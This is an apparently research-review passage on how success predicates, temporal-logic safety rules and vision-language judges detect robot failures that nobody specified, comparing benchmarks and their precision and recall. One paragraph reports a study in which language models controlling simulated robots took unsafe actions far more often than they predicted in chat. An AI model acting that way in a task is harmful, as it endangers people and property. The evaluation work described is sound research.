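# Whether vision-language judges can find robot failures nobody specified

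## What it means for a failure to be unspecified

Robot failure detection means deciding whether a robot's attempt at a task went wrong. It has become pressing with robots that run on a policy, a learned program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Nobody can predict what a policy will do by inspecting it, so developers run it, often thousands of times, and record each attempt as a rollout. Most groups do not have time to watch every rollout, so developers rely on programmed checks of the scene or, increasingly, on a vision-language model, which takes images or video along with text and replies in words. Either can pass a rollout that went wrong in a way nobody had specified beforehand.

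In one task from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, the robot must put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close the drawer. When the rollout ends, a short program counts it as a success if the drawer is closed and the bowl is inside. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to explain why such a test can mislead. It reports that in many runs counted as successes, the robot had dropped the object outside the cabinet, next to the door, and closing the door pushed it in.

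They don't say how often this happened, but they saw the same thing when inspecting runs by a simulated humanoid. The robot left a bottle outside an open cabinet, and the closing door swept the bottle inside. The end-of-run test passed the run, but a second set of checks that followed the task step by step reported a failure. The paper attributes 48 disputed runs on three tasks to gaps of this kind, but its counts for those tasks add up to 25, so the frequency is uncertain.

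The run succeeded by luck, so a developer should care how the bowl got there, though someone who only wants it put away may not.

### Failure oracles and their scores

In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides whether a test passed. A failure oracle is whatever decides whether a rollout failed. It may be a person, but three automatic kinds matter here.

A success predicate is a programmed yes-or-no test on the state of the scene. If a rollout passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the LIBERO predicate uses only the last of them:

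Closed(drawer, s_T) and In(bowl, drawer, s_T).

A temporal-logic rule is a formal condition on the whole course of the rollout. For example, "contact force never exceeds 200 newtons" requires force(s_t) ≤ 200 at every step t. An equally short rule would catch the swept-in bowl: when the drawer starts to close, the bowl must already be in it. Checking such rules requires measurements. Valle and colleagues note that contact forces, collisions and repeated drops all need extra specifications, and that forces and collisions also need simulator functions that expose them.

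A vision-language judge is a vision-language model that gives a verdict or a criticism in words. It needs only a recording and some text, so it also works on a real robot, where no program has access to the exact position of an object such as a bowl.

Scoring an oracle means comparing its verdicts with a reference that is assumed to be correct. The counts below come from the *MANGO* experiments, where the oracle is a set of step-by-step checks that language models wrote from the task instructions, and the reference is the benchmarks' own success predicates.

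| | Reference: failure | Reference: success |
|---|---|---|
| Checks report a failure | 1,667 | 166 |
| Checks report a success | 97 | 884 |

The oracle flags 1,667 of the 1,764 real failures, a recall of 0.95. It raises 1,833 flags in total, so its precision, the share of flags that are real failures, is 0.91. Its balanced accuracy is 0.89, the average of its accuracy on failures (0.95) and on successes (884 of 1,050, or 0.84). Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.50 whatever the ratio of failures to successes.

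A detector can have high recall even if it can't tell failure from success. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts, and two of them answered "failure" almost regardless of the video. One of the two got a perfect score on a set that contained only failures, but both performed at chance on every set balanced between successes and failures.

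Papers also differ in whether recall counts successes or failures. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of successes found, so four open models that labelled every video a success have a recall of 1.00. By the definition used here, which counts failures, their recall is zero.

The table uses the end-state predicate as its reference, so a check that correctly flags the swept-in bottle is counted among the 166 false alarms. Most of the 166 are real mistakes, because in 85 of them the generated checks contained wrong parameters. But an oracle that finds failures missing from the reference will always score lower on precision as a result, and only a person who looks at the rollout can identify those detections as correct.

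### What people see in runs that passed

Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) used human judgements as the reference in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*. They ran three policies on four simulated tasks (pick up an object, move it near another, put it in something, put it on something), with 500 scenes per task. They used standard success predicates, such as lifting the right object at least two centimetres for five consecutive frames in the pick-up task. Two engineers then watched the 908 successful runs and graded the quality of each as high, medium or low by written criteria, with a third to settle disagreements.

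They graded 404 runs high, 197 medium and 307 low. The grades changed the comparison between policies. On the pick-up task, the policy π0 succeeded 161 times and SpatialVLA 191 times, which looks close, but only 51 of π0's runs earned a high grade, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's.

A low grade could mean repeated drops or collisions, but it could also mean long hesitation. The 307 are therefore not a count of unsafe successes (rollouts that pass the success predicate but cause or risk harm along the way).

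The engineers found another 79 runs that the predicates had wrongly passed, for example because the object was already in its target position when the scene began. For the weakest policy, OpenVLA, these runs outnumbered the real successes on two tasks, by 10 to 9 for putting an object in and 13 to 6 for putting it on. This is a programming gap that a check on the starting state would close.

### Four senses of "nobody specified it"

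The program can lack a check for a failure that its programmers know about. The grading criteria in the 2025 study mention drops, collisions and changes in an object's orientation, but the predicates test for none of them. Writing a check takes work, and the simulator may not expose the quantity the check needs.

A failure can also be missing from the judge's prompt, the text given to the model along with the video. Depending on the wording, one prompt may mention a fault that another omits.

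The failure may also be missing from the judge's training examples. If someone fine-tuned a detector, meaning they trained it further on a chosen set of robot recordings, it is possible to check which failures the set included. Outsiders mostly cannot check this for a general model trained on a large part of the internet.

Finally, it may be a failure that no one has ever conceived. No example is possible, since writing one down would disqualify it.

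From here on, an unlisted failure is one not named in any predicate, temporal-logic rule or judge prompt in use. A failure can be unlisted even if it appears in the training examples or someone has thought of it.

In the drawer case, the program lacks a rule for a failure that people can now describe. It may once have been a failure nobody had thought of, because we can't tell from the predicate whether LIBERO's developers had considered that a bowl could go in by accident. Once someone has watched such a run and described it, any programmer can write the rule.

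In a second case, the task was to move one object near another. The graders marked a run down if the object ended up in a different orientation, because an open bottle of water could spill. People had therefore thought of this fault and included it in their written criteria, but the predicate omitted it. The numerical measures of smoothness and confidence that Valle and colleagues proposed in the same study did not capture it adequately either. Saurabh and colleagues later gave a vision-language judge the same grading criteria, so that prompt included the fault. They also tested a shorter prompt that asked only for success or failure and did not mention the fault.

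In the third case, described in *Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a robot told to hand scissors to a person holds the points towards them. The researchers asked two models to comment freely on videos of robots reaching their goal in an undesirable way. The prompt explained the job, gave two written examples of the answer format, and supplied up to 30 frames, but did not list faults to look for. A fault like the scissors is therefore not in the prompt, but it is surely in the training data, given how much has been written about passing scissors handle first. Somebody had also already thought of every fault in the test, because the researchers chose them from public robot videos, existing datasets and their own experience with policies.

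Evidence about one of these senses does not necessarily apply to another. If a judge notices a changed orientation when the rule is in its prompt, this shows that it can apply the rule, but not whether it would report the change without being given the rule. If it objects to the scissors without being told to, it is probably drawing on ordinary human advice, which may cover few of the odd things that learned policies do.

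Strong results on familiar examples also carry over poorly to new settings. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a judge on about 52,600 records of robot attempts and measured it by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure (guessing gives 0.5). The judge reached 0.993 on new recordings of the same robot model, but 0.890 on robots and laboratories absent from its training data, slightly below its base model's 0.900. Navasardyan and colleagues found the same pattern more broadly, with all five specialist detectors that they could compare with their base models doing worse than those models across sources. Both results concern new settings more than new kinds of failure, so they are only partial evidence about the effect of missing training examples.

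The published evidence is thinnest for failures nobody had conceived of. Most failure benchmarks use manufactured failures, made for example by disturbing a good trajectory or by pairing a recording of a success with a different instruction, so somebody had to think of each disturbance. *FailBench* is better in this respect because three quarters of its failures happened without being induced. Some of those may have surprised the people who recorded them, but they are labeled only as failures. A proper test would have to freeze the oracle before collecting new rollouts, then have people search the rollouts, including those the oracle passed, for anything they had not expected.

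A judge's bad results on specified failures are probably a better guide to how it will do on unspecified ones than its good results are. If a judge cannot tell whether a peg has gone into its hole when the prompt asks exactly that, it is unlikely to mention the peg unprompted.

### Closed and open questions

A closed question asks a judge whether a named condition was met. An open question asks what, if anything, went wrong, without naming candidates. In the drawer case, if the question is whether the bowl is in the drawer and the drawer is closed, even a judge with perfect eyesight should answer yes for the swept-in bowl, and so would miss the same failure the predicate misses. The judge has reason to mention the drop only if the question lets it comment on how the robot did the task.

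Most published tests of vision-language judges ask the closed question. In *FailBench*, each detector judges whether the attempt succeeded, and Navasardyan and colleagues state that their scores don't measure whether a detector can name the failure that occurred. Chen's judge produces a probability of success. *I-FailSense* (2025) defines its task as classifying trajectories as successes or failures against a written goal. *Guardian* (2025) breaks its results down by type of failure, but the predictions scored in that breakdown are still success or failure. The quality prompt of Saurabh and colleagues is also closed, since it tells the model to grade only by the listed rules. Other systems ask for an explanation or a correction, but Navasardyan and colleagues object that these answers still depend on correctly judging whether the attempt succeeded.

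Guan and colleagues ask the open question and define the target in set notation. Let S_g be the set of states that satisfy the instruction, and S_g* the subset that also respects common human preferences. The judge should recognise the states that satisfy the instruction but violate those preferences, S_g⁻ = S_g \ S_g*. No programmer can write out S_g* in full, because there is no complete list of the preferences. The notation covers the swept-in bowl only if a "state" includes the history of the run, because otherwise a lucky run and a competent one end in the same state. Their definition allows states to include this history but does not require it.

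Answers to an open question are also harder to score. Guan and colleagues measure recall as the share of human-annotated faults that the judge mentions. They had to read every criticism by hand to measure precision, since a judge may correctly point out a fault that the annotators missed. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, reached 69% recall and 62% precision. These figures are old, and they describe faults that people had already picked out.

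### Five views

Some would write more checks, because every surprise, once seen, can become a rule that runs on all later rollouts with little compute. Others would ask an open-ended judge, because nobody can list in advance everything that a robot in a kitchen might do wrong. Some doubt that the judge can see well enough, since the decisive contact between two small parts may fill only a few dozen pixels. Others doubt its independence, because even a judge that sees well may look only for the kinds of faults that its makers had in mind or that its prompt and training data cover. Still others would combine the methods in a cascade, a sequence of oracles in which each result determines what the next oracle examines, so that checks needing little compute run on every rollout and people review only a few.

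## The case for writing more checks

A rule gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same recording. Anyone can read it, object to it, change a number in it and rerun it on last year's rollouts. In a simulator, it can also use quantities that no camera shows, such as the force between a gripper and a cupboard door or the torque in a joint. People who favour specification think the bowl swept in by the closing drawer only shows that someone still needs to write a rule for that case.

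Several groups published such rules in 2026. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed numerical set in *SAFEVLA-BENCH*. They record forces, positions and torques while a policy runs and apply the rules afterwards, so the tasks, the success predicates and the policy's behaviour stay the same.

### From a rule to a severity

Fan and colleagues write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. In this notation, the earlier example of a 200-newton force limit looks like this:

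G_[0,T] ( f(t) < 200 )

Here f(t) is the largest contact force at time t, T is the end of the rollout, and G ("globally") means the condition must hold at every moment from 0 to T.

A yes-or-no verdict treats a peak of 201 newtons the same as a peak of 500. Signal temporal logic can separate them because it also defines a robustness, the margin by which a rollout keeps or breaks a rule. The margin at time t is 200 − f(t), and the robustness of the whole rollout is the smallest margin it reaches:

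ρ = min_t ( 200 − f(t) )

A rollout that peaks at 150 newtons has a robustness of 50. A peak of 201 gives −1 and a peak of 500 gives −300. A negative value means a violation.

Rules can include conditions, such as the benchmark's 15-degree limit on an object's tilt, which applies only while the robot is carrying the object and holds automatically at all other times. The logic defines the robustness of a set of rules as the smallest robustness of any rule in it. The sign of that number shows whether the rollout broke a rule, but the number's size means little, since one margin may be in newtons and another in metres.

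To make violations comparable, Fan and colleagues give each rule a second value, an anchor that marks a clearly severe violation. For contact force the anchor is 400 newtons. The severity is the distance past the limit, as a share of the distance from limit to anchor, with a cap at 1:

severity = min( 1, max(0, −ρ) / (400 − 200) )

The 201-newton peak has a severity of 1/200, or 0.005. The 500-newton peak comes to 300/200, or 1.5, which is capped at 1. A rollout's severity is that of its worst violation, and a policy's score is the average severity over all its rollouts, counting safe ones as zero.

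The anchor is a rough choice. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people, allows brief contact at twice the force of sustained contact. The benchmark takes its factor of two from that rule, although its scenes contain no people. Severity therefore measures how far a rollout went past a limit rather than how much damage it did, so a 150-newton knock could break a wine glass and still score zero.

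### What the rules find

SafeVLA-Bench has eight families of constraints.

| What the rule limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Largest force in any contact | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that the task does not involve | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a held object during transport | 15° |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm |
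| Torque in any joint | 87 N·m |
| Contact of the arm with itself | none |

Not every rule suits every task. A robot has to tilt a wine bottle to slide it into a rack, so the tilt rule does not apply there. A shared list of tags describes each task and its objects, and the program uses the tags to select three to seven rules for each task.

Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a collection of simulated kitchen tasks. Three policies appear in both groups, so there were 24 in total. On LIBERO, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of their rollouts broke at least one rule. Some of those rollouts also failed the task, but about 17% to 24% of all rollouts succeeded while breaking a rule.

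In the kitchens, between 38% and 56% of successful rollouts broke a rule, depending on the policy. Among five policies that started from the same scenes, the success rate ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of successes that broke a rule stayed between 45% and 48%. One of the five, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, had the highest success rate of all nine policies but ranked sixth in safety.

A small pilot on a real robot also found unsafe successes. A low-cost arm succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts to pick up grocery items and put them in a box. In four of the 26, the item slipped or fell before the intended release and landed in the box anyway. The arm has no force or torque sensors that the researchers could use, so one of them watched the videos and applied two of the eight rules by eye. On cheap hardware, then, written checks can lose their main advantage over a camera, which is access to force and torque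 data.

Some hazards depend more on the order of events than on any peak value. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) covers these with a logic that works on statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is grasping an object". Under one rule, a robot that has touched raw food must sanitise its gripper before grasping ready-to-eat food. No test of the final scene could enforce this, because a contaminated salad looks the same as a clean one.

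Their rules refer to properties such as "raw" or "fragile" instead of named objects, and a catalogue assigns 60 such properties to 262 kinds of object and fixture. A rule about raw food therefore covers a new kind of meat as soon as the catalogue lists it. Each rule runs as a small state machine during the rollout. After a violation, it waits until the robot has recovered and then resumes checking, so it can count and time repeated violations.

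Huang and colleagues monitored seven policies on 50 kitchen tasks and 40 LIBERO tasks, though not every policy ran on both sets. Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of kitchen rollouts and 3% to 27% of LIBERO rollouts broke at least one rule. On the kitchen tasks, the rate rose from 12% for single-skill tasks to 60% for the longest ones.

A third benchmark, *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher rates because its 97 tasks are built around hazards, so the rates don't measure how often robots cause harm in ordinary use. In one task, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If it simply grabs the can, the bottle falls, but the success predicate still passes the run because the can reaches the plate. Other tasks place a fragile object along the direct route, or let the robot put an object where it can roll away. In the rolling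 tasks, the simulation continues for five seconds after the robot reaches its goal.

Four policies completed 34% of these rollouts under the ordinary instruction, and 71% of their successes were unsafe. Every task contains a deliberate hazard and an obvious way to trigger it, so the 71% is not a base rate for ordinary tasks. It could also be too low, because each task has a single safety evaluator that checks only for the hazard its designers put there. A rollout counted as a "safe success" could have been unsafe in another way.

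### Whether the verdicts are right

All these rates depend on the rules working as intended, and even a sensible rule can easily go wrong. Huang and colleagues' template for a stable grasp requires that once the robot grasps an object, the grasp stays stable until the robot releases it. Taken literally, this marks a rollout as a failure if it ends with the robot still holding the object correctly, because the release never comes. It also misses some real drops, because an object that slips out of the gripper and lands can register as a release. Huang and colleagues replaced the template with two rules and added exceptions for moments when contact detection flickers. In the same way, the ten templates they present became 20 working rules.

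They then had a person review the 81 violations that the monitors had reported in recordings of humans operating the robots by remote control, and the reviewer confirmed all of them. This is good evidence that the monitors seldom raise false alarms on such recordings. The monitors also reported violations in 6.6% of the cases they judged in policies' kitchen rollouts, compared with 0.73% in human kitchen recordings, which suggests that they respond to real differences in behaviour.

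The audit provides much less evidence about misses. The reviewer examined only 19 cases that the monitors had passed, and agreed with the monitors on all of them. If 15% of all passes were wrong, a random sample of 19 would still contain no error about one time in twenty. The 73 kitchen violations were 0.73% of the cases, which implies roughly 10,000 cases, but the reviewer checked only nine kitchen passes. Learned policies also make mistakes that human operators don't, so even the result on false alarms may not fully apply to them.

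SafeStage has better evidence on this point. Reviewers watched 240 policy rollouts and labelled each as safe or unsafe without seeing the automatic verdicts. Measured against their labels, the evaluators had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 98.8%. The evaluators and reviewers agreed on 160 violations, the evaluators alone reported seven, and the reviewers alone reported two. Some of the seven may be real, because, as Luo and colleagues note, brief contacts can be hard to see on video.

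But the reviewers could see the task's safety requirement as they watched. They were answering a closed question, so the high recall applies only to the hazard the question named. If a robot avoided the bottle but dented the shelf, neither the evaluator nor the reviewer had to report the dent.

A rule written to catch a specific failure can also miss most cases of it. In navigation research, some programs infer that a robot has hit something when it is told to go forward and barely moves. But in the usual simulator setting, a robot that hits a wall slides along it, so it does move. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) compared this check with the simulator's own contact flag for six navigation agents on 1,839 routes. The check missed the contact in 78% to 88% of the episodes that contained it. For one agent, the check found contact in 6.4% of successful episodes, while the flag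 found it in 41.7%.

The flag marked contact in between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes. It records when the edge of the walkable area cuts a movement short, but it doesn't measure force or damage. A robot that brushes a door frame therefore gets the same mark as one that drives into a glass cabinet.

SafeVLA-Bench may contain a similar gap. Its rule against slipping recorded no violations in 14,400 LIBERO rollouts, although slips accounted for all four unsafe successes on the real arm. The published formula may explain this, because it only requires a gripped object to stay less than 2 centimetres below a baseline height. If the baseline is the height from which the robot lifted the object, as the benchmark's definition of transport implies, an object raised by 20 centimetres could slide down by ten and still satisfy the rule. An outsider can spot this possible flaw by reading one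 line, which is a real advantage of rules. But it also means that a table may show zero violations because the rule missed them.

### Where to draw the line

How many successful rollouts are unsafe depends heavily on the thresholds. With a force limit of 200 newtons, an average of 46% of successful kitchen rollouts are unsafe. Fan and colleagues recalculated this with other limits and got 71% at 100 newtons and 26% at 500. The order of the policies changes less. When the thresholds change moderately, the new order's rank correlation with the original averages 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. But at 500 newtons, the policy with the best safety rate changed in all five task collections, counting ties as changes.

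The number of force violations also depends on how long a violation must last to count. In LIBERO rollouts that exceed the force limit, the longest stretch above it typically lasts one control step, or a twentieth of a second. Counting only violations of at least two steps removes 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% in the kitchens. Under that rule, 10% to 22% of rollouts by the successful LIBERO policies are still unsafe, as are 26% to 46% of successful kitchen rollouts.

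A force spike of this kind is the best example of something that a rule can detect but a camera can't. The simulator is also least reliable for these spikes. It calculates contact once per step, which smooths brief impacts, and Fan and colleagues warn that the size of the peaks is partly a product of the software. So some of the violations that no video would show might not have happened to a physical robot.

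Other groups set different thresholds. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) counts sustained contact with fixed furniture as hazardous above 10 newtons. It also counts a collision if the robot moves a bystander object by more than a centimetre or turns it by more than 0.1 radians, about six degrees. A steady 50-newton push against a shelf is therefore a violation in RoboPRO but acceptable in SafeVLA-Bench, while nudging a cup by seven millimetres is a violation only in SafeVLA-Bench. Huang and colleagues tolerate forbidden contact for up to 20 recorded steps, or one second, which is longer than most of the force spikes in SafeVLA-Bench.

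Unsafe success occurs under all of these definitions. In RoboPRO's cluttered scenes, the best policy succeeded in 61% of rollouts and succeeded without a collision in 48% of rollouts. But an exact rate such as "46% of successes are unsafe" depends mostly on the limit someone chose for counting a success as unsafe.

In one kitchen task, the robot has to take an object out of a drawer and put it on the counter. Every successful rollout by every policy broke a rule. On three other tasks, even the policy that broke rules least often did so in more than half of its successes. The policies might all make the same avoidable mistake, such as leaning on the drawer, or the rule might forbid contact that the task requires, just as the tilt rule would forbid putting the wine bottle in the rack.

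Fan and colleagues think the pattern points to the task as posed more than to any one policy, but say it does not prove that the violation is unavoidable. One demonstration by a human operator without the violation would show that it can be avoided. Luo and colleagues made a similar check from the start, keeping a task only if they had confirmed that a robot could complete it safely. Until someone does the same for the drawer task, its 100% figure is weak evidence about the policies.

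### Catching up or trailing

Supporters of specification can take it as progress that each new benchmark adds rules earlier ones lacked. Within a year, researchers went beyond end-state predicates and wrote rules for impact, tilt, contamination, objects that rest on other objects, and objects that roll away after release. These rules can run on every later rollout, and on old ones if the recordings include the measurements they need.

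Adding a check also takes little programming. As a trial, Fan and colleagues added a rule against twisting loads, such as those from a gripper levering against a drawer front. The rule took 87 new lines across seven files, about 35 of them code or settings. Checking 600 stored rollouts against all the rules, including the new one, took 1.3 seconds on one processor core. The new rule flagged between 4% and 6.5% of rollouts, depending on the policy, and most of the flagged rollouts had passed the existing rules.

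Rules can also supply training data. Fan and colleagues used their rules to identify safe and unsafe successes among 1,600 rollouts, then trained a policy to prefer the safe ones. The share of the policy's rollouts that broke no rule rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. They used the same rules to select the training examples and evaluate the policy, so the gain applies to the hazards those rules cover.

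Perhaps the best argument for writing more checks is that a rule can name an effect without specifying its cause. "No bystander object moves more than five millimetres" covers a cup that the robot hits with its elbow, drags along with a cloth, or knocks over by shaking the table. Nobody has to imagine these events beforehand, so a short list of effects could cover a large number of accidents. SafeVLA-Bench takes this approach fairly systematically. It sorts everything in a scene into robot, handled object and surroundings, and looks for harmful effects between each pair.

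Sceptics can point to the same benchmark to argue that the list of checks will always lag behind the failures. The rule against twisting loads was easy to code and worked at the first attempt, but its developers kept it out of the safety score because they could not justify its limit. They had taken the number from the data sheet for the arm's joints, and it has no clear meaning for a load on the gripper.

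According to Fan and colleagues, the benchmark lacks the signals needed to measure other hazards, including spills, heat damage and closeness to people. If the stored recordings can't supply those signals, someone must add the instruments and run the policies again. Measurement is harder on real robots. Of the nine signals that the eight rule families use, three are available on an ordinary arm, five need calibration or modelling, and the ninth, the movement of bystander objects, needs an external tracking system. SafeManip also relies on exact object positions and contacts from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate from noisy sensors.

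Broad rules have exceptions, which can let failures go undetected. When a LIBERO task asks the robot to put a mug in a microwave and close the door, SafeVLA-Bench turns off the rule about bystander objects, because moving the door is part of the task. The rule stays off for the whole rollout, so a robot that gently pushes a second mug off the table while reaching for the first would not break it, and might not break any other rule.

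Fan and colleagues base their rules on safety standards, hardware limits and earlier benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues base theirs on a workplace safety manual and a food hygiene code from the United States government. People knew about all of these hazards long before anyone trained a robot policy. The growing list may therefore show that programmers are working through a backlog of familiar dangers. That work is useful, but it reveals little about failures that no one has conceived of.

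The test outlined earlier, with a frozen oracle and an open search by people, could decide between the two readings if someone repeated it for successive sets of rules. If the share of problems outside the rules shrank with each new set, specification would be catching up. The human checks in SafeManip and SafeStage can't measure that share, because the reviewers started from a named rule.

The evidence so far favours writing more checks where the harm is a physical effect that the simulator records. A few general limits on force and movement already flag thousands of rollouts that success predicates pass, without anyone having to foresee the exact accident. The case against is stronger where the harm depends on what an object is for or how a person would react. A robot that holds out scissors with the points forward may exert little force, disturb nothing and keep a steady grip. A programmer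 could forbid this in a line or two of code, but only if they had anticipated it.

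## The case for asking an open-ended judge

People who favour an open question argue that nobody can list all the ways a household task can go wrong, but that people recognise most of them on sight. Vision-language models have probably absorbed much of the knowledge people use to do this, because they learned from a vast amount of human text and images. A model that watches a rollout and answers an open question should therefore flag faults that no rule covers.

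### Whether anyone could list the failures

Guan and colleagues contrast robot tasks with the game of Go, where a programmer can write down every rule and a program can check any move. Household tasks have no complete set of rules. In the videos they collected, a vegetable jumps out of a frying pan, a ceramic bowl lands on its side and bounces upright in its box, and lotion drips onto the outside of its own bottle. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about robots in general. They argue that real failures are often subtle and combine with each other, so a fixed set of labels such as "spillage" or "unstable grasp" loses much of the detail.

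A defender of written rules can reply that a short list of harms may still cover countless incidents, as the limit on how far bystander objects may move does. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), a physical safety benchmark, draws its scenarios from injury reports and a taxonomy of safety constraints. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the hazards in 438 household videos into four categories: blunt force, cutting and piercing, damage to the surroundings, and a group that combines heat, electricity and chemicals.

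This reply works well where a sensor or simulator can measure the harm. But "chemical hazard" is only a category, and something still has to detect that the robot has put bleach next to the salad. A list of injuries also leaves out faults that hurt nobody, such as squashing a slice of bread while picking it up.

### Whether people know a failure when they see it

The best evidence that people notice differences nobody told them to look for comes from *RoboArena*, in which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised tests of robot policies at seven universities. Each evaluator chose a task and ran two policies on it without knowing which was which. They gave each policy a progress score, then explained in their own words which they preferred. The organisers let them decide what mattered. Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same score but still clearly preferred one, for example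 because it moved more swiftly or confidently.

However, people can't see failures that a camera doesn't show, such as the brief force spikes that Fan and colleagues recorded. Luo and colleagues treat their reviewers' labels as a visual check rather than an error-free reference, partly because small clearance violations are hard to see in a video. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that people usually learn how a particular policy fails only after watching several of its rollouts.

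People may also disagree about what they have seen. Two annotators labeled each of the 438 videos in HomeSafe-Bench, and 238 videos needed another round because the two chose different categories or placed the key moments too far apart. But every video contained a hazard, and the disagreements were about its type and timing.

The claim therefore holds best for visible, everyday faults. This limitation matters less because rules already handle forces better than people do.

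### Whether models have absorbed the knowledge

Models do well when the question is in words. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, both now several generations old, agreed with human judgement on about 90% of questions based on hospital injury reports. Random answers agreed 49% of the time.

A model may not apply knowledge it can state in words to a scene in front of it. *SayDo* (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on the same hazardous situations in several settings. These included an imagined case in a chat and control of a simulated robot, where the model saw the results of its actions as it went. Over six of the hazardous tasks, 14% of episodes were unsafe in the imagined chat and 42% in simulated control. The unsafe share rose from 37% to 98% on a task involving a spilled culture,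 but only from 3% to 5% on a cleaning task.

A judge has an easier job than those models had, because it doesn't have to choose the next movement and can see how the rollout ended. The result is a reason to distrust safety scores from written questions, but it doesn't measure how well a model judges recordings.

Sudhakar and colleagues raise a different doubt, about the training data. People mostly release robot recordings for training policies, and such recordings tend to show successes. Even common failures may therefore be rare in the large models' training data, and a particular policy's failures may look different from those. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to compare moments from rollouts, leaving out the failed rollouts lowered its accuracy at telling success from failure by 26%. Without fine-tuning, Gemini 3 was right in 54.7% of such comparisons, where guessing gives 50%.

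Many of these comparisons depend on small differences, such as a gripper that is a millimetre out of line. The model may have scored low because it lacks knowledge of what robot failures look like, or because it can't detect the differences. Guan and colleagues had tried to separate these explanations in 2024, as part of the first thorough test of an open-ended judge on robot behaviour.

### The test by Guan and colleagues

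They collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks and arranged them into 114 test cases. Each case includes a video of a task completed in an undesirable way, a second video with the same fault, a video of acceptable performance, a list of the faults, and a written narration of the first video. Most of the videos show a person using a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot gripper, because this was safer and made filming easier. The faults are probably easier to see than those of a learned policy, which may hesitate, miss and recover several times before anything goes wrong.

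The judge was GPT-4V, in the version available in January 2024. It had to identify "any undesirable, potentially harmful, or risky behaviors". On the faulty videos it produced 262 criticisms, with a recall of 69% and a precision of 62%. In 116 cases, which made up most of the errors, the model described something that had not happened in the video.

Only 69% of the valid criticisms identified both the fault and a cause that a robot could act on. In one trial on a real robot, a language model wrote the control program and received the criticisms. GPT-4V's criticism was that pasta sauce had dripped from a spoon between the jar and the bowl. The robot then took a different path and dripped again, because the criticism did not include draining the spoon over the jar first. Other corrections worked, with the robot turning the scissors round after one criticism and no longer crushing the bread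 after about five rounds.

A much bigger problem was that GPT-4V found fault with 94% of the acceptable videos, and almost all of these complaints were about events that had not occurred. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, which could take only 16 frames at a time, by contrast missed most of the faults, with a recall of 18%. It criticised only 43% of the faulty videos and 28% of the acceptable ones.

To test whether the problem was knowledge or vision, the researchers gave GPT-4 the written narrations instead of the videos. It located and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases, which is the study's strongest support for the idea of absorbed knowledge. But the narrators knew what the fault was, and someone who writes that the gripper "bumps into the pot with eggs in it" has already done the difficult part, which is picking out the relevant event. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the narrations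 had already filtered the information. GPT-4 could recognise these faults from a description, but the result doesn't show whether a model would pick them out from everything else visible in a kitchen.

In a further experiment, people checked the events mentioned in each criticism and told GPT-4V which of them had not happened. Precision rose from 62% to 98%, but recall fell from 69% to 63% because the model tended to delete a criticism that contained a false detail, even if the rest was right, instead of correcting it. Other tools might do this checking in a working system, but the experiment used people and treated their checks as free of mistakes.

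### What a flag is worth

The precision of 62% applies only to videos that contain a fault. In practice most rollouts may be acceptable, and a developer needs to know how many of the flagged ones are truly bad. This depends on three quantities: the share of all rollouts that are bad (p), the share of bad rollouts that the judge flags (r), and the share of acceptable rollouts that it flags (f). The share of flagged rollouts that are truly bad is

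p·r / ( p·r + (1 − p)·f )

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rollouts are bad, so p is 0.05. The flag rates that Guan and colleagues report then give these results:

| | GPT-4V alone | GPT-4V with perfect feedback | Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rollouts flagged, of 50 | 46 | 39 | 21 |
| Acceptable rollouts flagged, of 950 | 892 | 17 | 267 |
| Share of flagged rollouts that are bad | 5% | 70% | 7% |

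GPT-4V alone would flag 938 of the 1,000 rollouts, and 5% of those would be bad, the same share assumed for all 1,000. The model flagged faulty and acceptable videos at almost the same rate, so its balanced accuracy was 0.50. If 300 of the 1,000 rollouts were bad instead, about 30% of the flagged ones would be.

The judge would also flag some bad rollouts for the wrong reason. GPT-4V criticised 93% of the faulty videos but mentioned only 69% of the faults in them.

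With perfect feedback, a person would review 56 rollouts and find 39 of the 50 bad ones among them. That would be useful, but it leaves little room for more false flags. At this base rate, a judge that catches 78% of bad rollouts can flag no more than about 4% of acceptable ones if at least half of its flags are to be right.

GPT-4V provided more information about quality when it compared two videos than when it judged one. Given an acceptable and a faulty performance of the same task, it preferred the acceptable one 96% of the time, so it did extract some information about quality from the frames. But when it compared an acceptable video with its mirror image, it called the two equally good in only 3.7% of cases and otherwise invented a flaw in one. A developer who compared every new rollout with a good example would learn which was better, but not whether the new one was bad.

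### What was unspecified in that test

The prompt did not list the faults in these videos, but the researchers had thought of each one in advance and staged it.

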